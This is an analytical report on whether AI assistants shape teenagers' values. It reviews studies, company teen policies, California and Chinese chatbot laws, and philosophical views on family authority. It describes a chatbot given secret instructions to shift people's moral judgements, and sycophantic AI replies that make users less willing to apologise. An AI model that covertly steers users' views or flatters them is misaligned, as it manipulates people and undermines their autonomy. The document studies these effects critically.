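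### A chatbot with instructions to change people's minds

*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, by Yue Teng and colleagues, describes an experiment in Hong Kong that tested whether a chatbot could change people's moral judgements and whether the change lasted. The 53 participants, whose average age was 23, rated eight acts from 1 (not at all immoral) to 9 (extremely immoral). One was a father requiring his son to become an airline pilot like him. After rating each act, participants had a five-minute conversation with a chatbot and then rated the act again.

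For four of the acts, the chatbot discussed the act and had secret instructions to shift the person's rating. If the first rating was above 5, the chatbot raised considerations that might excuse the act, such as pressure on the person who did it. If the rating was below 5, the chatbot raised more serious concerns, such as harm that cannot be undone. For the other four acts, which served as a control, a chatbot discussed a neutral topic, such as whether cats or dogs make better pets. About two weeks later, 47 of the participants rated all eight acts again.

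The ratings that the chatbot tried to lower fell from an average of 7.48 to 6.98 straight after the conversation and 6.81 two weeks later. A group of 26 people also had ratings that it tried to raise, and these rose from 3.19 to 4.44 and then 4.67. The control ratings averaged 5.58 before the neutral conversations, 5.55 afterwards and 5.38 two weeks later.

Some of this movement would probably have happened without any persuasion. A rating reflects a person's settled view, but also chance, such as their mood or how they read the sentence. An unusually high rating is often partly the result of chance, which probably won't raise it as much the next time. High ratings therefore tend to fall when people answer again, and low ratings tend to rise, an effect called *regression to the mean*. The chatbot also pushed high ratings down and low ratings up, so its influence worked in the same direction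 as this effect.

A formula gives the size of the drift:

expected second score = mean + *r* × (first score − mean)

Here *r* is the correlation between the two sets of ratings. The people who completed the study had a mean first rating of 6.06, although the paper does not specify which acts this covers. It also does not report *r*. If *r* were 0.7, the expected second score for the high ratings would be:

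6.06 + 0.7 × (7.48 − 6.06) = 7.05

The actual rating after the conversation was 6.98. On these assumptions, drift would account for 0.43 of the 0.50-point fall and leave only 0.07 for the chatbot. The table also shows the result if *r* were 0.9.

| Chatbot's aim | First rating | Expected if *r* = 0.7 | Expected if *r* = 0.9 | Actual, straight after | Actual, two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
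| Lower the rating | 7.48 | 7.05 | 7.34 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Raise the rating | 3.19 | 4.05 | 3.48 | 4.44 | 4.67 |

People can easily remember an answer they gave five minutes ago, so *r* may have been close to 0.9 at first, in which case the chatbot would account for most of the immediate change. Over two weeks, *r* was probably lower. A value of about 0.53 would explain the whole fall in the high ratings over that period, and about 0.48 the whole rise in the low ones. Drift could therefore explain much of the change, though it seems unlikely to explain all of it.

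The steady average of the control ratings does not rule out drift, because high ratings could have fallen while low ones rose. Teng and colleagues therefore split the control ratings at 5 in a supplementary analysis. Straight after the neutral conversations, neither the high nor the low control ratings had changed significantly, while the ratings that the chatbot had tried to change had moved. This is reasonable evidence of an immediate effect, though for the high ratings the result only just reached statistical significance.

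Their evidence that the effect lasted is weaker. The ratings that the chatbot had lowered did not fall significantly further between the end of the session and the follow-up, which the researchers take as a sign that persuasion persisted. But the high control ratings fell over the same period, which the researchers attribute to regression to the mean, so the gap between the two sets of ratings narrowed. The supplementary analysis does not test whether the ratings the chatbot targeted fell further from first rating to follow-up than equally high control ratings did, which would be the most useful comparison.

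The neutral conversations were not an ideal control either. Spending five minutes thinking about why a father might push his son towards a career may make people less certain that it is wrong, whoever they are talking to. A balanced discussion of the same act would have been a fairer comparison. Randomly assigning the chatbot to argue for leniency or strictness would also have separated its influence from drift in participants' judgements.

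Participants found the chatbot as likeable and convincing as the neutral one, so Teng and colleagues suggest that participants were unaware of its influence. This evidence is indirect, because people can like a chatbot and still notice that it keeps raising the other side of the argument.

### Advice with and without reasons

Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) did choose the side of the advice at random. Their paper, *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, reports three experiments with British adults. In one dilemma, someone has promised to sell an old laptop to an uncle for $200 and then finds that it would sell for $300 online. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, wrote advice both for keeping the promise and for taking the better price.

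In the first experiment, 189 people read six dilemmas with either selfish or unselfish advice and marked on a 100-point scale what the person should do. Those who read selfish advice gave answers about 13 points more selfish. Attributing the advice to ChatGPT rather than to a philosopher made no detectable difference, although participants rated the philosopher as more reliable.

In the second experiment, 490 people first asked a program for advice on everyday problems. It gave half of them useful answers and the other half absurd ones, such as recommending daily interpretive dance and potted plants to someone whose teammates were not doing their share. Participants rated the absurd program far lower. Yet when it later gave sensible-sounding selfish advice about a dilemma, their answers moved about 18 points toward that advice, the same as for people who had used the program that gave useful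 answers.

The third experiment tested whether the reasons given for advice mattered. All 663 participants received selfish advice from the program. Some received ordinary reasons with it, others received only a restatement of the dilemma, and the rest received ridiculous reasons, such as that laptops might become sentient and feel unappreciated. Advice without reasons was as persuasive as advice with ordinary ones, while advice with ridiculous reasons moved people about 7 points in the opposite direction.

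Landes and colleagues infer that people defer to advice that seems good enough, without weighing the arguments for it. Another explanation is that the ordinary reasons were not very good, and better ones might have persuaded more people. In the first experiment, participants rated the quality of the selfish advice at 39 out of 100 on average, compared with 79 for the unselfish advice.

On a scale from −50 for the selfish option to 50 for the unselfish one, the average answer fell from 25 to 17 in the two groups that received ordinary reasons or none. Participants still favoured the unselfish option, but less strongly. Similarly, an assistant might make a girl a little less sure that she should obey her parents without leading her to disobey them.

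Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025), in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, found a much larger effect. They asked 1,269 American adults whether it is right to push a stranger off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley from killing five people. Participants first read advice for or against sacrificing one life to save five. The advice came with or without an argument, and the researchers attributed it either to ChatGPT or to an unnamed moral adviser. The table shows how many thought it right to push the stranger.

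| Source and form of advice | Advised in favour | Advised against |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, with an argument | 70% | 27% |
| ChatGPT, without an argument | 77% | 23% |
| Moral adviser, with an argument | 75% | 18% |
| Moral adviser, without an argument | 78% | 19% |

Once again, neither the source nor the argument made a reliable difference. *Justification optional*, the published version of the paper, suggests that advice gives people an easy way out of a dilemma. A teenager struggling with a dilemma late at night may want the same relief, and can ask an assistant for advice at any hour.

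The effect would probably be smaller for a real family quarrel. Few people have a settled view on whether to push a stranger off a bridge, and participants had nothing to lose by either answer. The results also exclude anyone who could not correctly identify the advice and its source afterwards, and people who pay little attention to advice are less likely to follow it. ChatGPT wrote the advice in December 2022, soon after its release. By the time the researchers wrote their paper, it reliably recognised the dilemma and no longer took a side.

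People outside Britain and America can also be influenced by AI they do not especially trust. *Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures* (2026) reports a study of 6,896 people in 12 countries. They generally trusted human advisers more than AI, particularly when the advice was *utilitarian* (recommending whatever had the best overall consequences). Yet they tended to move their judgements towards the AI's advice, especially when it was *deontological* (based on duties or rules). An assistant might therefore persuade teenagers more easily by appealing to a promise or a right than by calculating who benefits, but the study did not test this with teenagers.

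Preferring AI advice can be reasonable. *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* (Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch, 2026) compared answers by GPT-4 with those of the New York Times's ethics columnist. The 187 judges, who included business students, scholars and clergy, found the two equally useful, and 57% preferred the AI when they had to choose. If an assistant's advice is often good, following it on a given occasion may do a teenager no harm. The concern is that by deferring to it, she may stop practising moral reasoning herself.

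These experiments make it harder to tell what Kim and colleagues' results mean for values. Children in that study trusted the relational chatbot more, but adults in these experiments followed advice about equally whether or not they trusted its source. A friendly manner could therefore make an assistant pleasant to confide in without making its advice more persuasive.

### Advice that takes the user's side

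*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* tested this possibility along with the effects of sycophancy. Myra Cheng and colleagues ran three experiments with 2,405 American adults, whose average age was 38. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a conflict where Reddit users had judged them to be in the wrong, then read a reply that either supported or criticised what they had done.

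In the third experiment, 800 people each recalled a real conflict from their own lives and discussed it with an AI model over eight turns. One version of the model supported the user's actions about as often as leading commercial assistants did at the time, while the other tended to disapprove. On seven-point scales, people who talked to the supportive version rated themselves 1.04 points more in the right and 0.49 points less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

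In the experiments with imagined conflicts, participants also wrote a message to the other person. Half of those who had received sycophantic replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with three-quarters of the others. These messages are more convincing evidence than ratings alone because writing an apology is closer to making one, though the conflict was not the participants' own. The sycophantic replies mentioned the other person less often and were less likely to discuss that person's point of view, which may be why they discouraged apologies.

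Part of the difference could have come from the critical replies. Cheng and colleagues did not include a neutral version, because people often took neutral replies as approval. The experiments show that support and criticism have different effects, but not how far either would shift someone's existing view. For example, we cannot tell from the results how likely a supportive assistant is to stop a girl from apologising to her mother if she would otherwise have done so.

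Participants trusted the sycophantic model more and were about 13% more likely to say they would use it again for similar questions. This could create a cycle in which people return because the model agrees with them, and receive more agreement. But the researchers measured intentions after one session, not whether people returned.

Cheng and colleagues also varied the tone of the reply in one of the imagined conflicts. A warm, human-like tone had no significant effect on how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends. PsyPost's *New research reveals how humans judge the moral minds of artificial intelligence* describes another experiment, in which single conversational cues did not make people trust a chatbot's reply to a moral dilemma. These results suggest that an assistant's advice would keep most of its effect if developers removed its declarations of friendship. They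 do not rule out that warmth has a stronger effect on children, who felt much closer to the relational chatbot, or an effect that develops over months.

People who were told that a reply came from an AI instead of a human considered it worse and less trustworthy, but it affected their judgements just as much. Its influence was stronger among people who thought the source was objective. That could matter for young people like those in Hopelab's interviews who turned to AI because it seemed neutral.

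For a teenager, a missed apology can have further effects. Suppose a girl has shouted at her mother about a friend, and the assistant tells her that her anger was justified. She may still believe that people should be kind to their parents, but if she does not apologise, her mother may become colder and the girl may confide in her less. The assistant would then have become more important to the girl by affecting that relationship, without changing her values.

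### From one conversation to a lasting value

The adults in these experiments may be easier or harder to influence than teenagers. The impressionable years hypothesis suggests that young people's attitudes change more easily, and in Kim and colleagues' experiment, younger children trusted the relational chatbot slightly more than older ones did. But many of the adults judged invented cases in which they had no stake. Cheng and colleagues found effects about twice as large in one of their imagined conflicts as in people's real ones, though participants read one reply about the imagined conflict and had a conversation about the real one. Still, a teenager who already has strong feelings about her friend may be harder to persuade than an adult judging an invented case.

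Changing a single judgement is also far from changing a value. In Teng and colleagues' experiment, participants rated how immoral each act was and how severely the person deserved to be punished. The chatbot had little consistent effect on the punishment ratings. Teng and colleagues point out that its instructions concerned only immorality, and that deciding on punishment involves further considerations. But if a conversation does not reliably change another judgement about the same act, it is less likely to change how someone judges a different act. Researchers could test this by also asking participants about cases the chatbot had not discussed.

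Most of these experiments also used more deliberate persuasion than ordinary advice does. Teng and colleagues instructed their chatbot to change people's ratings, and Landes and colleagues asked GPT-4o to argue for one option. An assistant that leans slightly towards personal choice would sometimes mention the parents' side, and in many conversations the question would not come up, so each conversation would probably have a smaller effect. Cheng and colleagues' experiment with real conflicts is closer to ordinary use, although newer assistants are less sycophantic than the ones the experiment matched.

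A teenager who confides regularly may have hundreds of conversations, so small effects could add up. The total depends heavily on how fast they fade. Suppose that one conversation a week moves her 0.2 points on a nine-point scale, always in the same direction, and that half of her accumulated shift fades before the next conversation. Her total shift would level off at 0.4 points. If only a tenth faded each week, it would reach about 2 points within a year.

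Even a 2-point shift might not last after a teenager stopped talking to the assistant. If it went on fading by a tenth each week, less than 0.01 points would remain a year later. For the view to become a lasting value, something other than the conversations would have to sustain it. She might make friends who share it, or find that it helps her decide other questions. Researchers cannot distinguish a slow fade from a permanent change with a single follow-up after two weeks, so they would need to test people several times over many months.

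Because it would be unethical to spend a year trying to make 14-year-olds less obedient, researchers could instead randomly assign teenagers to one of two acceptable assistants, such as one that recommends what to do and one that first asks what they think. Parents and teenagers would know about both versions and agree to either. The researchers could then compare the teenagers' values before the study, at its end and a year later, using questions about situations they had never discussed with the assistant.

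## What developers and laws now require

Most rules on how assistants should treat minors are about safety, especially suicide, sexual content and emotional dependence. Developers and lawmakers have written much less about what an assistant should tell a teenager about how to live. Some safety rules could still affect teenagers' values by limiting how long they can confide in an assistant, how affectionate its replies are and how much it remembers.

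### ChatGPT's rules for teenagers

In December 2025, OpenAI added principles for users aged 13 to 17 to its Model Spec. *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) lists four commitments. ChatGPT should put teenagers' safety first, even when that conflicts with other goals. It should also encourage offline relationships and trusted resources, avoid talking down to teenagers or treating them as adults, and set clear expectations.

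They give little guidance on the girl whose parents dislike her friend. The friendship is an offline relationship and her parents are presumably trusted resources, so an assistant that encourages both supports both sides of the quarrel. Treating her as neither a small child nor an adult rules out the crudest answers, but it doesn't settle how much say her parents should have.

The rules are clearer when there is danger. According to CDO Magazine, they put safety above autonomy where there is a risk of harm, and prohibit advice that would help teenagers hide unsafe behaviour from their parents or caregivers. If the friend's brother drives the girl home after drinking, ChatGPT should not help her hide it from her parents. The rules are less clear on whether it may help her meet the friend secretly for coffee, which is disobedient but not obviously unsafe.

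OpenAI's rules on influence apply to users of all ages. Its *Model Spec* (2025) commits the company not to let anyone use its models to manipulate people or undermine human autonomy. It also tells ChatGPT to describe the main views on contested questions fairly and not to steer users towards an agenda of its own. These rules suit politics better than family quarrels, because an assistant that often recommends healthy boundaries has no agenda in the ordinary sense, and few people would consider boundaries a contested question.

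OpenAI also offers ready-made teen policies to other companies that build on its models. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Releases Prompt-Based Safety Policies For Teens* (2026) lists the first six topics: graphic violence, graphic sexual content, harmful body ideals, dangerous activities, romantic or violent role-play, and age-restricted goods. None concerns family conflict, religion or culture.

Since August 2026, OpenAI has automatically placed users in ChatGPT for Teens if they give an age from 13 to 17 or its software estimates that they are under 18. If the estimate is uncertain, the user gets the teen version, and adults can prove their age to leave it. TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards* (2026) cautions that age prediction and the automated protections have limits.

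The teen version of ChatGPT is barred from using romantic language or encouraging dependence, but it can still be warm. On a teen account linked to a parent's, with parental controls on, Common Sense Media staff found that the user could choose a "friendly" style and increase the chatbot's warmth and enthusiasm. Common Sense Media's *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* quotes OpenAI's position that personalisation does not blur the line between a tool and a human relationship.

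Teenagers can turn up ChatGPT's warmth setting, but that does not show that ChatGPT breaks its own rules when they do. Judging by the experiments on warmth, the setting may have more effect on how often teenagers confide than on what they come to believe.

### What parents can see

OpenAI introduced parental controls for ChatGPT on 29 September 2025 (*Introducing parental controls*, 2025). Once a parent and a teenager link their accounts, the parent can set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable and turn off features such as voice and memory. According to OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT*, a filter for sensitive content is on by default, and so is a setting that lets OpenAI use the teenager's conversations to improve its models. Unless someone turns that setting off, what the teenager confides may help train later versions.

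Parents cannot read their teenager's conversations. According to OpenAI's *Parental controls in ChatGPT*, they receive safety notifications only in limited situations, and these include only the information they need to help. In July 2026 the company extended the alerts to cases where it bans a linked teenager's account for violent activity. OpenAI's *Esittelyssä käytönvalvonta*, the Finnish version of the announcement, adds that the alerts are not meant for fiction, gaming, political discussion or general anger.

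The girl's mother might therefore hear about an emergency, but not about three months of advice on whether a 15-year-old has to obey her parents. This privacy makes it easier for teenagers to be honest and protects those whose parents would punish them for what they wrote.

Teenagers can also turn off ChatGPT's parental controls, according to Axios' *How OpenAI's new ChatGPT parental controls work* (2025), published at the launch. eWeek's *ChatGPT Now Has Safety Features For Teens* explains that ChatGPT notifies the parents when this happens. The controls therefore depend on the teenager's cooperation, which is probably hardest to get in families that are already quarrelling.

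### Developers that exclude minors

Anthropic bars under-18s from its own Claude app. Since July 2026, it has required some users to verify their age or identity, which can involve a government ID and a live selfie (Elad, 2026, *Anthropic Introduces Age Checks and ID Verification for Claude*). Other companies can let minors use products built on Claude if they add safeguards. Anthropic's *Child safety guidance for developers* mentions age verification, content filtering and monitoring among the possible measures.

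A 15-year-old may talk to Claude through another company's homework app. Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should adjust its answers if it seems to be talking with a minor, but should not guess someone's age from weak evidence. The constitution has no equivalent of OpenAI's separate set of principles for teenagers.

The constitution discusses values at more length than the other rules do. It asks Claude to respect people's choices, including choices Claude would not make, and to be wary of making the world less diverse. By default, Claude should not volunteer opinions on hot-button political issues such as abortion. If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can provide it while showing that it cares about the person having other sources of support.

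Anthropic wrote these passages with adults in mind, and they can conflict when the user is 15. Respecting the girl's choices favours letting her decide about her friend, while respect for different ways of life might favour her parents' view of what a daughter owes them. The constitution does not rank one above the other. The rule about hot-button issues would not keep Claude from giving an opinion either, because few people would consider a daughter's friendship a hot-button issue.

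Character.AI has gone furthest among the companion apps in restricting minors. It ended open-ended chat for users under 18 by 25 November 2025, less than a month after announcing the change, and offered them tools for making stories and videos instead. This should stop the minors it identifies from habitually confiding in its chatbots. But it may have little effect on confiding overall, because the children in the keystroke study confided more often in general assistants.

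Like OpenAI, Meta and Google treat romance with a chatbot as a greater risk to teenagers than advice from one, and both still let teenagers use their general assistants. In October 2025, Meta announced that parents would be able to switch off their teenagers' private chats with its AI characters and see the topics their teenagers discussed. In January 2026, it paused teenagers' access to the characters while it built a new version, but let them keep using its assistant, Meta AI. Google lets teenagers use Gemini from the age of 13, or later in some countries, and parents can give younger children access through its Family Link controls.

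### California's two laws

California's SB 243, in force since 1 January 2026, covers "companion chatbots", which it defines by what they can do rather than how companies sell them. Under the text in LegiScan's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), a companion chatbot gives human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over multiple interactions. This definition could include ChatGPT as well as Character.AI.

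When an operator, meaning a company that makes such a chatbot available, knows a user is a minor, it must also disclose that the chatbot is an AI, remind the user to take a break at least every three hours, and take reasonable steps against sexually explicit images and suggestions. Few children would probably see a three-hour reminder, since most of those in the keystroke study typed little in a day. People injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

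A much stricter law, SB 1119, will replace these duties. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 10 September 2026. It is also called Adam's Law, after Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died by suicide in 2025 and whose parents sued OpenAI. The company supported the law, according to *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026).

According to *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026), the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but most of the new duties start on 1 July. It also deletes SB 243's three duties to minors, apparently from January, so there may be six months when neither set applies.

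Operators will have to determine every user's age or give everyone the protections meant for children. They must also take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from doing certain things with users under 18. In the text that GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) reproduces, these include:

- claiming to be human, conscious or capable of emotion
- expressing or simulating romantic interest
- claiming to understand the child because of a special relationship
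- encouraging the child to rely on it for emotional support
- using excessive praise or flattery
- discouraging the child from sharing health or safety concerns with a professional or suitable adult
- encouraging the child to get round parental controls or conceal her use of the chatbot.

Much of the list effectively bans the relational style. It would also conflict with Anthropic's constitution, which allows Claude to express any emotions it may have where appropriate. A company that built an app for Californian teenagers on Claude would probably have to instruct it not to express them.

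The ban on flattery covers only part of sycophancy. An assistant that tells the girl she is brave and wise for standing up to her parents might break the rule, depending on what she has done. It probably wouldn't break the rule by agreeing with her every night without praising her, yet the experiments on sycophancy suggest that such agreement can make people less willing to apologise.

The rule about suitable adults is also narrow. If the girl is frightened of the brother's driving, the chatbot must not discourage her from telling her mother. If she only wants to see a friend her parents dislike, the chatbot might be allowed to tell her to keep it to herself, because a friendship is not necessarily a health or safety concern and the ban on concealment covers only her use of the chatbot.

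Adam's Law also sets defaults that only a parent can change. A child can chat with one operator's chatbots for up to one hour at a time and two hours a day, and notifications are off. A girl who writes for twenty minutes every evening would be well within these limits, so they restrict heavy use more than habitual confiding.

The memory rule may affect her more. By default, a chatbot cannot use a child's earlier conversations in later ones, so if she types that it has happened again, she will have to explain what "it" is. For children aged 16 and over, an operator can leave memory on if it has effective safeguards, such as controls that stop the chatbot from returning to risky topics. If memory increases influence by making an assistant seem like someone who knows her, the default should weaken the second link in the argument. But the experiment on chatbot memory suggests that she might also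 confide more in a chatbot without memory.

When a threat of self-harm is credible and imminent, the law requires an operator either to notify a parent whose account is linked or to give the child a direct way to reach a crisis line. An operator that notifies a parent must tell the child, and it should not notify a parent if that would put the child at risk of serious harm. The law makes no such exception elsewhere for a parent who may be part of the danger. Lecher describes a stricter rule, reporting that operators will have to alert parents if a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm.

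Before releasing a chatbot, operators must assess the risk of physical or financial harm, severe psychological harm, serious intrusions on privacy and unlawful discrimination. None of these covers a girl who gradually comes to value independence more than her parents would like.

### China's rules on emotional AI

China's Interim Measures on human-like interactive AI came into force on 15 July 2026. Five government agencies issued them jointly (Economic Information Daily, *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect*, 2026). The measures ban providers from offering minors virtual companions or romantic partners (CGTN, 2026) and from generating content for minors that could encourage unsafe behaviour, provoke extreme emotions or promote harmful habits (Xinhua, *China regulates AI human-like interaction services to protect minors*, 2026).

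China's rules cover services that imitate a human personality to provide continuing emotional interaction. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) gives customer service as an example of what is excluded. A general assistant with a plain manner may therefore be excluded too, but it could be covered if it writes as a devoted friend. California's definition is broader because it depends on what a chatbot can do.

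Just Security argues that China is trying to regulate emotional attachment directly, while American state laws focus on protecting children and preventing suicide. It recommends that the United States treat emotional dependence as a risk at every age. That would address one way an assistant might gain influence, but not the advice it then gives.

China also prescribes values. Its new measures add to existing AI rules, including 2023 measures that require public generative AI services to uphold the "core socialist values". The government lists twelve, including patriotism, harmony, freedom and equality. Obedience to parents is not on the list, so even this requirement doesn't settle the girl's question, though an assistant might appeal to harmony when advising her to give way.

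### Other countries and states

New York passed a law on companion chatbots before California did, but the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* identifies California's SB 243 as the first to include protections designed for minors. Eichen and Leong report that Colorado's 2026 law requires companies to estimate users' ages for any conversational AI service open to the public. The main federal law on children's data, the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act, covers only children under 13, so it excludes most of the teenagers who confide in chat assistants.

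The European Union's AI Act comes closer to regulating influence itself. Since February 2025 it has prohibited AI systems that distort people's behaviour through manipulative techniques, or by exploiting a weakness due to their age, if this causes or is likely to cause significant harm. An app that used guilt to keep a lonely 13-year-old from logging off might be banned. A chatbot whose advice slightly favoured personal choice almost certainly would not be, because both the distortion and the harm would be hard to show.

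Since July 2025, Britain's Online Safety Act has required the services it covers to protect children from material that promotes suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. The regulator, Ofcom, said in 2024 that the Act covers some chatbots, such as those that search the web or let users share their output. Australian industry codes that took effect in March 2026 require companion chatbots to keep sexual and self-harm material from minors. Neither country's rules cover the ordinary advice an assistant gives about parents, faith or friends.

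### Professional guidance

In a June 2025 health advisory on AI and adolescents, the American Psychological Association asked developers to protect young people from exploitation, manipulation and the erosion of real-world relationships. The association also commented on an early draft of OpenAI's principles for teenagers, which may be one reason the advisory and the principles both encourage human contact.

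In a statement OpenAI published with those principles, the association's chief executive, Arthur Evans, called for adults to supervise young people's use of AI thoroughly and discuss it with them, so that teenagers examine what chatbots offer critically and learn to think independently. This is closer to advice about values than most of the legal rules are, but it concerns how teenagers form their views, not which views they should hold.

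Parents may find it hard to supervise conversations they cannot read, but they can still ask what the assistant recommended and whether their teenager agrees.

### One quarrel under different rules

The table applies the most detailed rules to a disagreement between a teenager and her family.

| Rules | Does it urge her towards trusted adults? | Can parents see chats? | May it claim affection? | What if family norms and her wishes conflict? |
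|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's teen rules | Yes | No, but they may get safety alerts | It must not use romantic language or imply that it has feelings | Safety comes before autonomy if there is a risk of harm; otherwise there is no fixed answer |
| Anthropic's constitution | It should care that users have other sources of support | Anthropic does not offer accounts to minors | It may express any emotions it has, where appropriate | It should respect both her choices and different traditions, with no ranking |
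| SB 243 | Only towards crisis services | No requirement | No ban | No rule |
| Adam's Law, from July 2027 | It must not discourage her from telling adults about health or safety concerns | No requirement, but parents can request a child's data | It must not claim emotions or simulate romantic interest | No general rule |

The rules are most alike on romance and danger. Developers offer general principles on family norms, and the Californian laws barely address them, so an assistant's response depends on its training and what the teenager types. Lawmakers may have good reasons to avoid the subject. Requiring assistants to support parents would fail some teenagers badly, while requiring support for teenagers' independence would impose a value that many families reject.

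### Whether companies keep to the rules

Outside tests, such as *SAFE-Teen* and the audit of companion apps that De Freitas cites, mostly cover safety. They can show whether a chatbot does something a rule forbids. A commitment to treat teenagers like teenagers is harder to test, because two careful graders could disagree about whether a reply was condescending.

A chat assistant's behaviour can also differ from its developer's published aims, as Anthropic's measurements of sycophancy in Claude show. No comparable figures are public for teenagers using ChatGPT, Gemini or Meta AI.

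Adam's Law will require independent audits, and California's attorney general will publish an annual report on them from 2028. Auditors will check whether operators comply with the law's rules on age checks, time limits and crisis procedures. An operator could also ask them to test its chatbot's advice on family quarrels, but the law does not require it.

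## How far an assistant should defer to family and culture

Developers' principles and California's laws leave open what an assistant should say when a teenager and her family disagree about how she should live. One option is *deference*, which means giving weight to the wishes or norms of her family or culture because they are theirs, even where the assistant would have answered otherwise. Suppose a girl's parents have told her to stay away from a friend, and she asks the assistant whether she has to. The assistant defers if it gives weight to their wishes even though nothing she has written counts against the friend. If it advises her to obey because the friend's brother drives drunk, it is not deferring, since it would give anyone that advice.

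How much an assistant should defer to family and culture depends on who should have a say in what a child comes to value, a question experiments cannot answer. Philosophers have made a case for the parents, the child and the community she grows up in.

### The parents' claim

One argument for parents rests on *expressive liberty*. The political theorist William Galston, in *Freedom of Conscience* (2004), defines this as a presumption that people may live by their own understanding of what gives life meaning. Applied to families, the argument goes as follows:

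1. There are many good ways to live, and no single ranking of them is right for everyone.
2. People should therefore be free, within limits, to live by their own convictions.
3. For many people, raising children is a central part of living by their convictions.
4. So anyone who interferes with how parents raise their children needs a strong reason.

Galston was writing about governments. A company cannot fine parents or take their children away, so perhaps it needs less justification than a government would. But parents have no vote on how a company trains its assistant, whereas they can vote against a government.

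The best objection is that step 3 moves from a person's own life to someone else's. Swift points out in *Parents' Rights, Children's Religion* that nobody thinks a man may raise his neighbour's child in his own religion, so a father needs some further reason to do this to his own child, who cannot leave. Galston (2012) accepts in *Parents, Government, and Children* that parents' liberty has limits, partly because each child is a separate person. Within those limits, he thinks a society with deep moral disagreements should give families as much freedom as it can. His defenders could add that somebody will influence the child anyway, and that a software company has no better claim to do so than her parents.

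The philosophers Adam Swift and Harry Brighouse start instead from what children need. They argue that children need love and authority from the same few adults, because they learn self-control, empathy and eventually independent judgement from people they identify with. Parents, they believe, have whatever rights this relationship requires. It requires parents to be open and spontaneous, so a father may say grace at meals and take his daughter to church to show her what matters to him. He may hope she comes to share his faith, but Swift concludes that he has no right to use his authority to make her a believer, because the relationship doesn't require it. Swift treats honesty and respect for other people differently, because teaching them is part of a parent's job.

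This view is hardest on a mother who believes that her son will be damned unless he shares her faith. She may be unable to love him without trying to lead him to that faith. Swift replies that she still exceeds her authority by trying, but that her son could reasonably forgive her. He concedes that parents who deny the importance of independent judgement will reject his argument from the start. In *Why the Family?*, the philosopher Ferracioli objects that Brighouse and Swift neglect the different stages and cultural settings of family life. This objection matters for chat assistants because families all over the world use them.

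If parents' relationship with their child justifies their influence, an assistant lacks that justification and should be at least as reluctant as a parent to lead a child towards or away from faith. But Swift also thinks children should encounter other beliefs as real options at suitable ages, and an assistant could help with that.

### The child's claim

In 1980 the philosopher Joel Feinberg argued that a child has a *right to an open future*. Adults are entitled to choose their own religion, work and partner. A child cannot yet make these choices, but other people can take them away before she grows up, for example by denying her an education. She therefore has *rights in trust*, which *The child's right to an open future* (2013) describes as rights that children cannot yet exercise. Adults must protect them until she can use them.

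Feinberg's test case was *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), in which the US Supreme Court allowed Amish parents to take their children out of school after the eighth grade, at about 14. *A Friendly Critique of a Child's Right to an Open Future* (Bandman, 2001) uses the case to discuss a 15-year-old who has no say in her schooling. Justice William Douglas, who dissented in part, wanted courts to hear from the children. Hearing from them might not settle the matter, because respecting a 15-year-old's sincere wish to leave school and farm could close off choices that she would want at 25.

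Critics reply that no upbringing is neutral. Growing up on an Amish farm without television makes some adult lives easier and others harder, and so does growing up in a city flat with three screens. If parents had to keep every option open, all of them would fail. Millum, in *No right to an open future*, finds no compelling argument for a distinctive right to an open future, and thinks a child's interests and other, less controversial rights can support whatever is sound in the idea.

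Feinberg's defenders can make the more modest claim that a child needs enough options, not all of them. She should learn to read, know that people live in other ways, and be able to leave without losing everyone she loves. This is close to Millum's view, and both imply that an assistant should not withhold facts a teenager needs in order to choose.

The child's claim also limits how an assistant may influence her, because her options should include living as her grandmother did. If for four years its replies treat living with one's parents after marriage as a failure to grow up, she may find it hard to take that life seriously, even if it would have suited her.

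### The community's claim

Some parents speak for their community as well as their own household. Religious minorities argue that certain school requirements threaten their communities' traditional ways of life, according to *Parents' Rights and Children's Interests* (2015). Plough's *Daily Dig for November 12* makes the argument in religious terms, saying that a covenant with God joins one generation to the next and cannot survive unless parents are free to raise their children as they see fit.

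The argument applies to assistants only if they influence children in the same direction, as tests of their cultural leanings suggest they may. A small change in the share of children who stay in a community could matter over several generations. In a hypothetical community of 10,000, couples have 2.5 children on average and 85% of the children stay when they grow up. The community grows by about 6% a generation, to about 12,700 members after four generations. If only 75% stay, it shrinks by about 6% a generation, to about 7,700. No study has shown that assistants have such an effect.

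A community's survival is a poor reason to keep a particular girl in it. Swift's complaint about parents who use children for their own ends applies to communities too. It is also unclear who speaks for a community, since an elder, the girl's mother and her older cousin may describe its rules differently.

A more modest version of the claim survives this objection. A community has no right to its children's loyalty, but it can reasonably object to losing them because of a leaning in the assistant that the company never chose and nobody debated. To address this, the assistant should describe life inside the community as accurately and sympathetically as life outside it, without going so far as to tell the girl to stay.

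### What the law says about these claims

All three claims have some support in the United Nations' *Convention on the Rights of the Child*, a treaty of 1989 that every UN member except the United States has ratified. Four of its articles matter most here:

- Article 5 requires states to respect the rights and duties of parents and, where local custom provides for it, the extended family or community. They may guide the child in using her rights, in a way that fits her *evolving capacities*, meaning her growing ability to decide for herself.
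- Article 12 gives a child who can form her own views the right to express them on all matters that affect her. Adults must give them due weight, depending on her age and maturity.
- Article 14 protects her freedom of thought, conscience and religion, and lets parents direct her in using it as her capacities develop.
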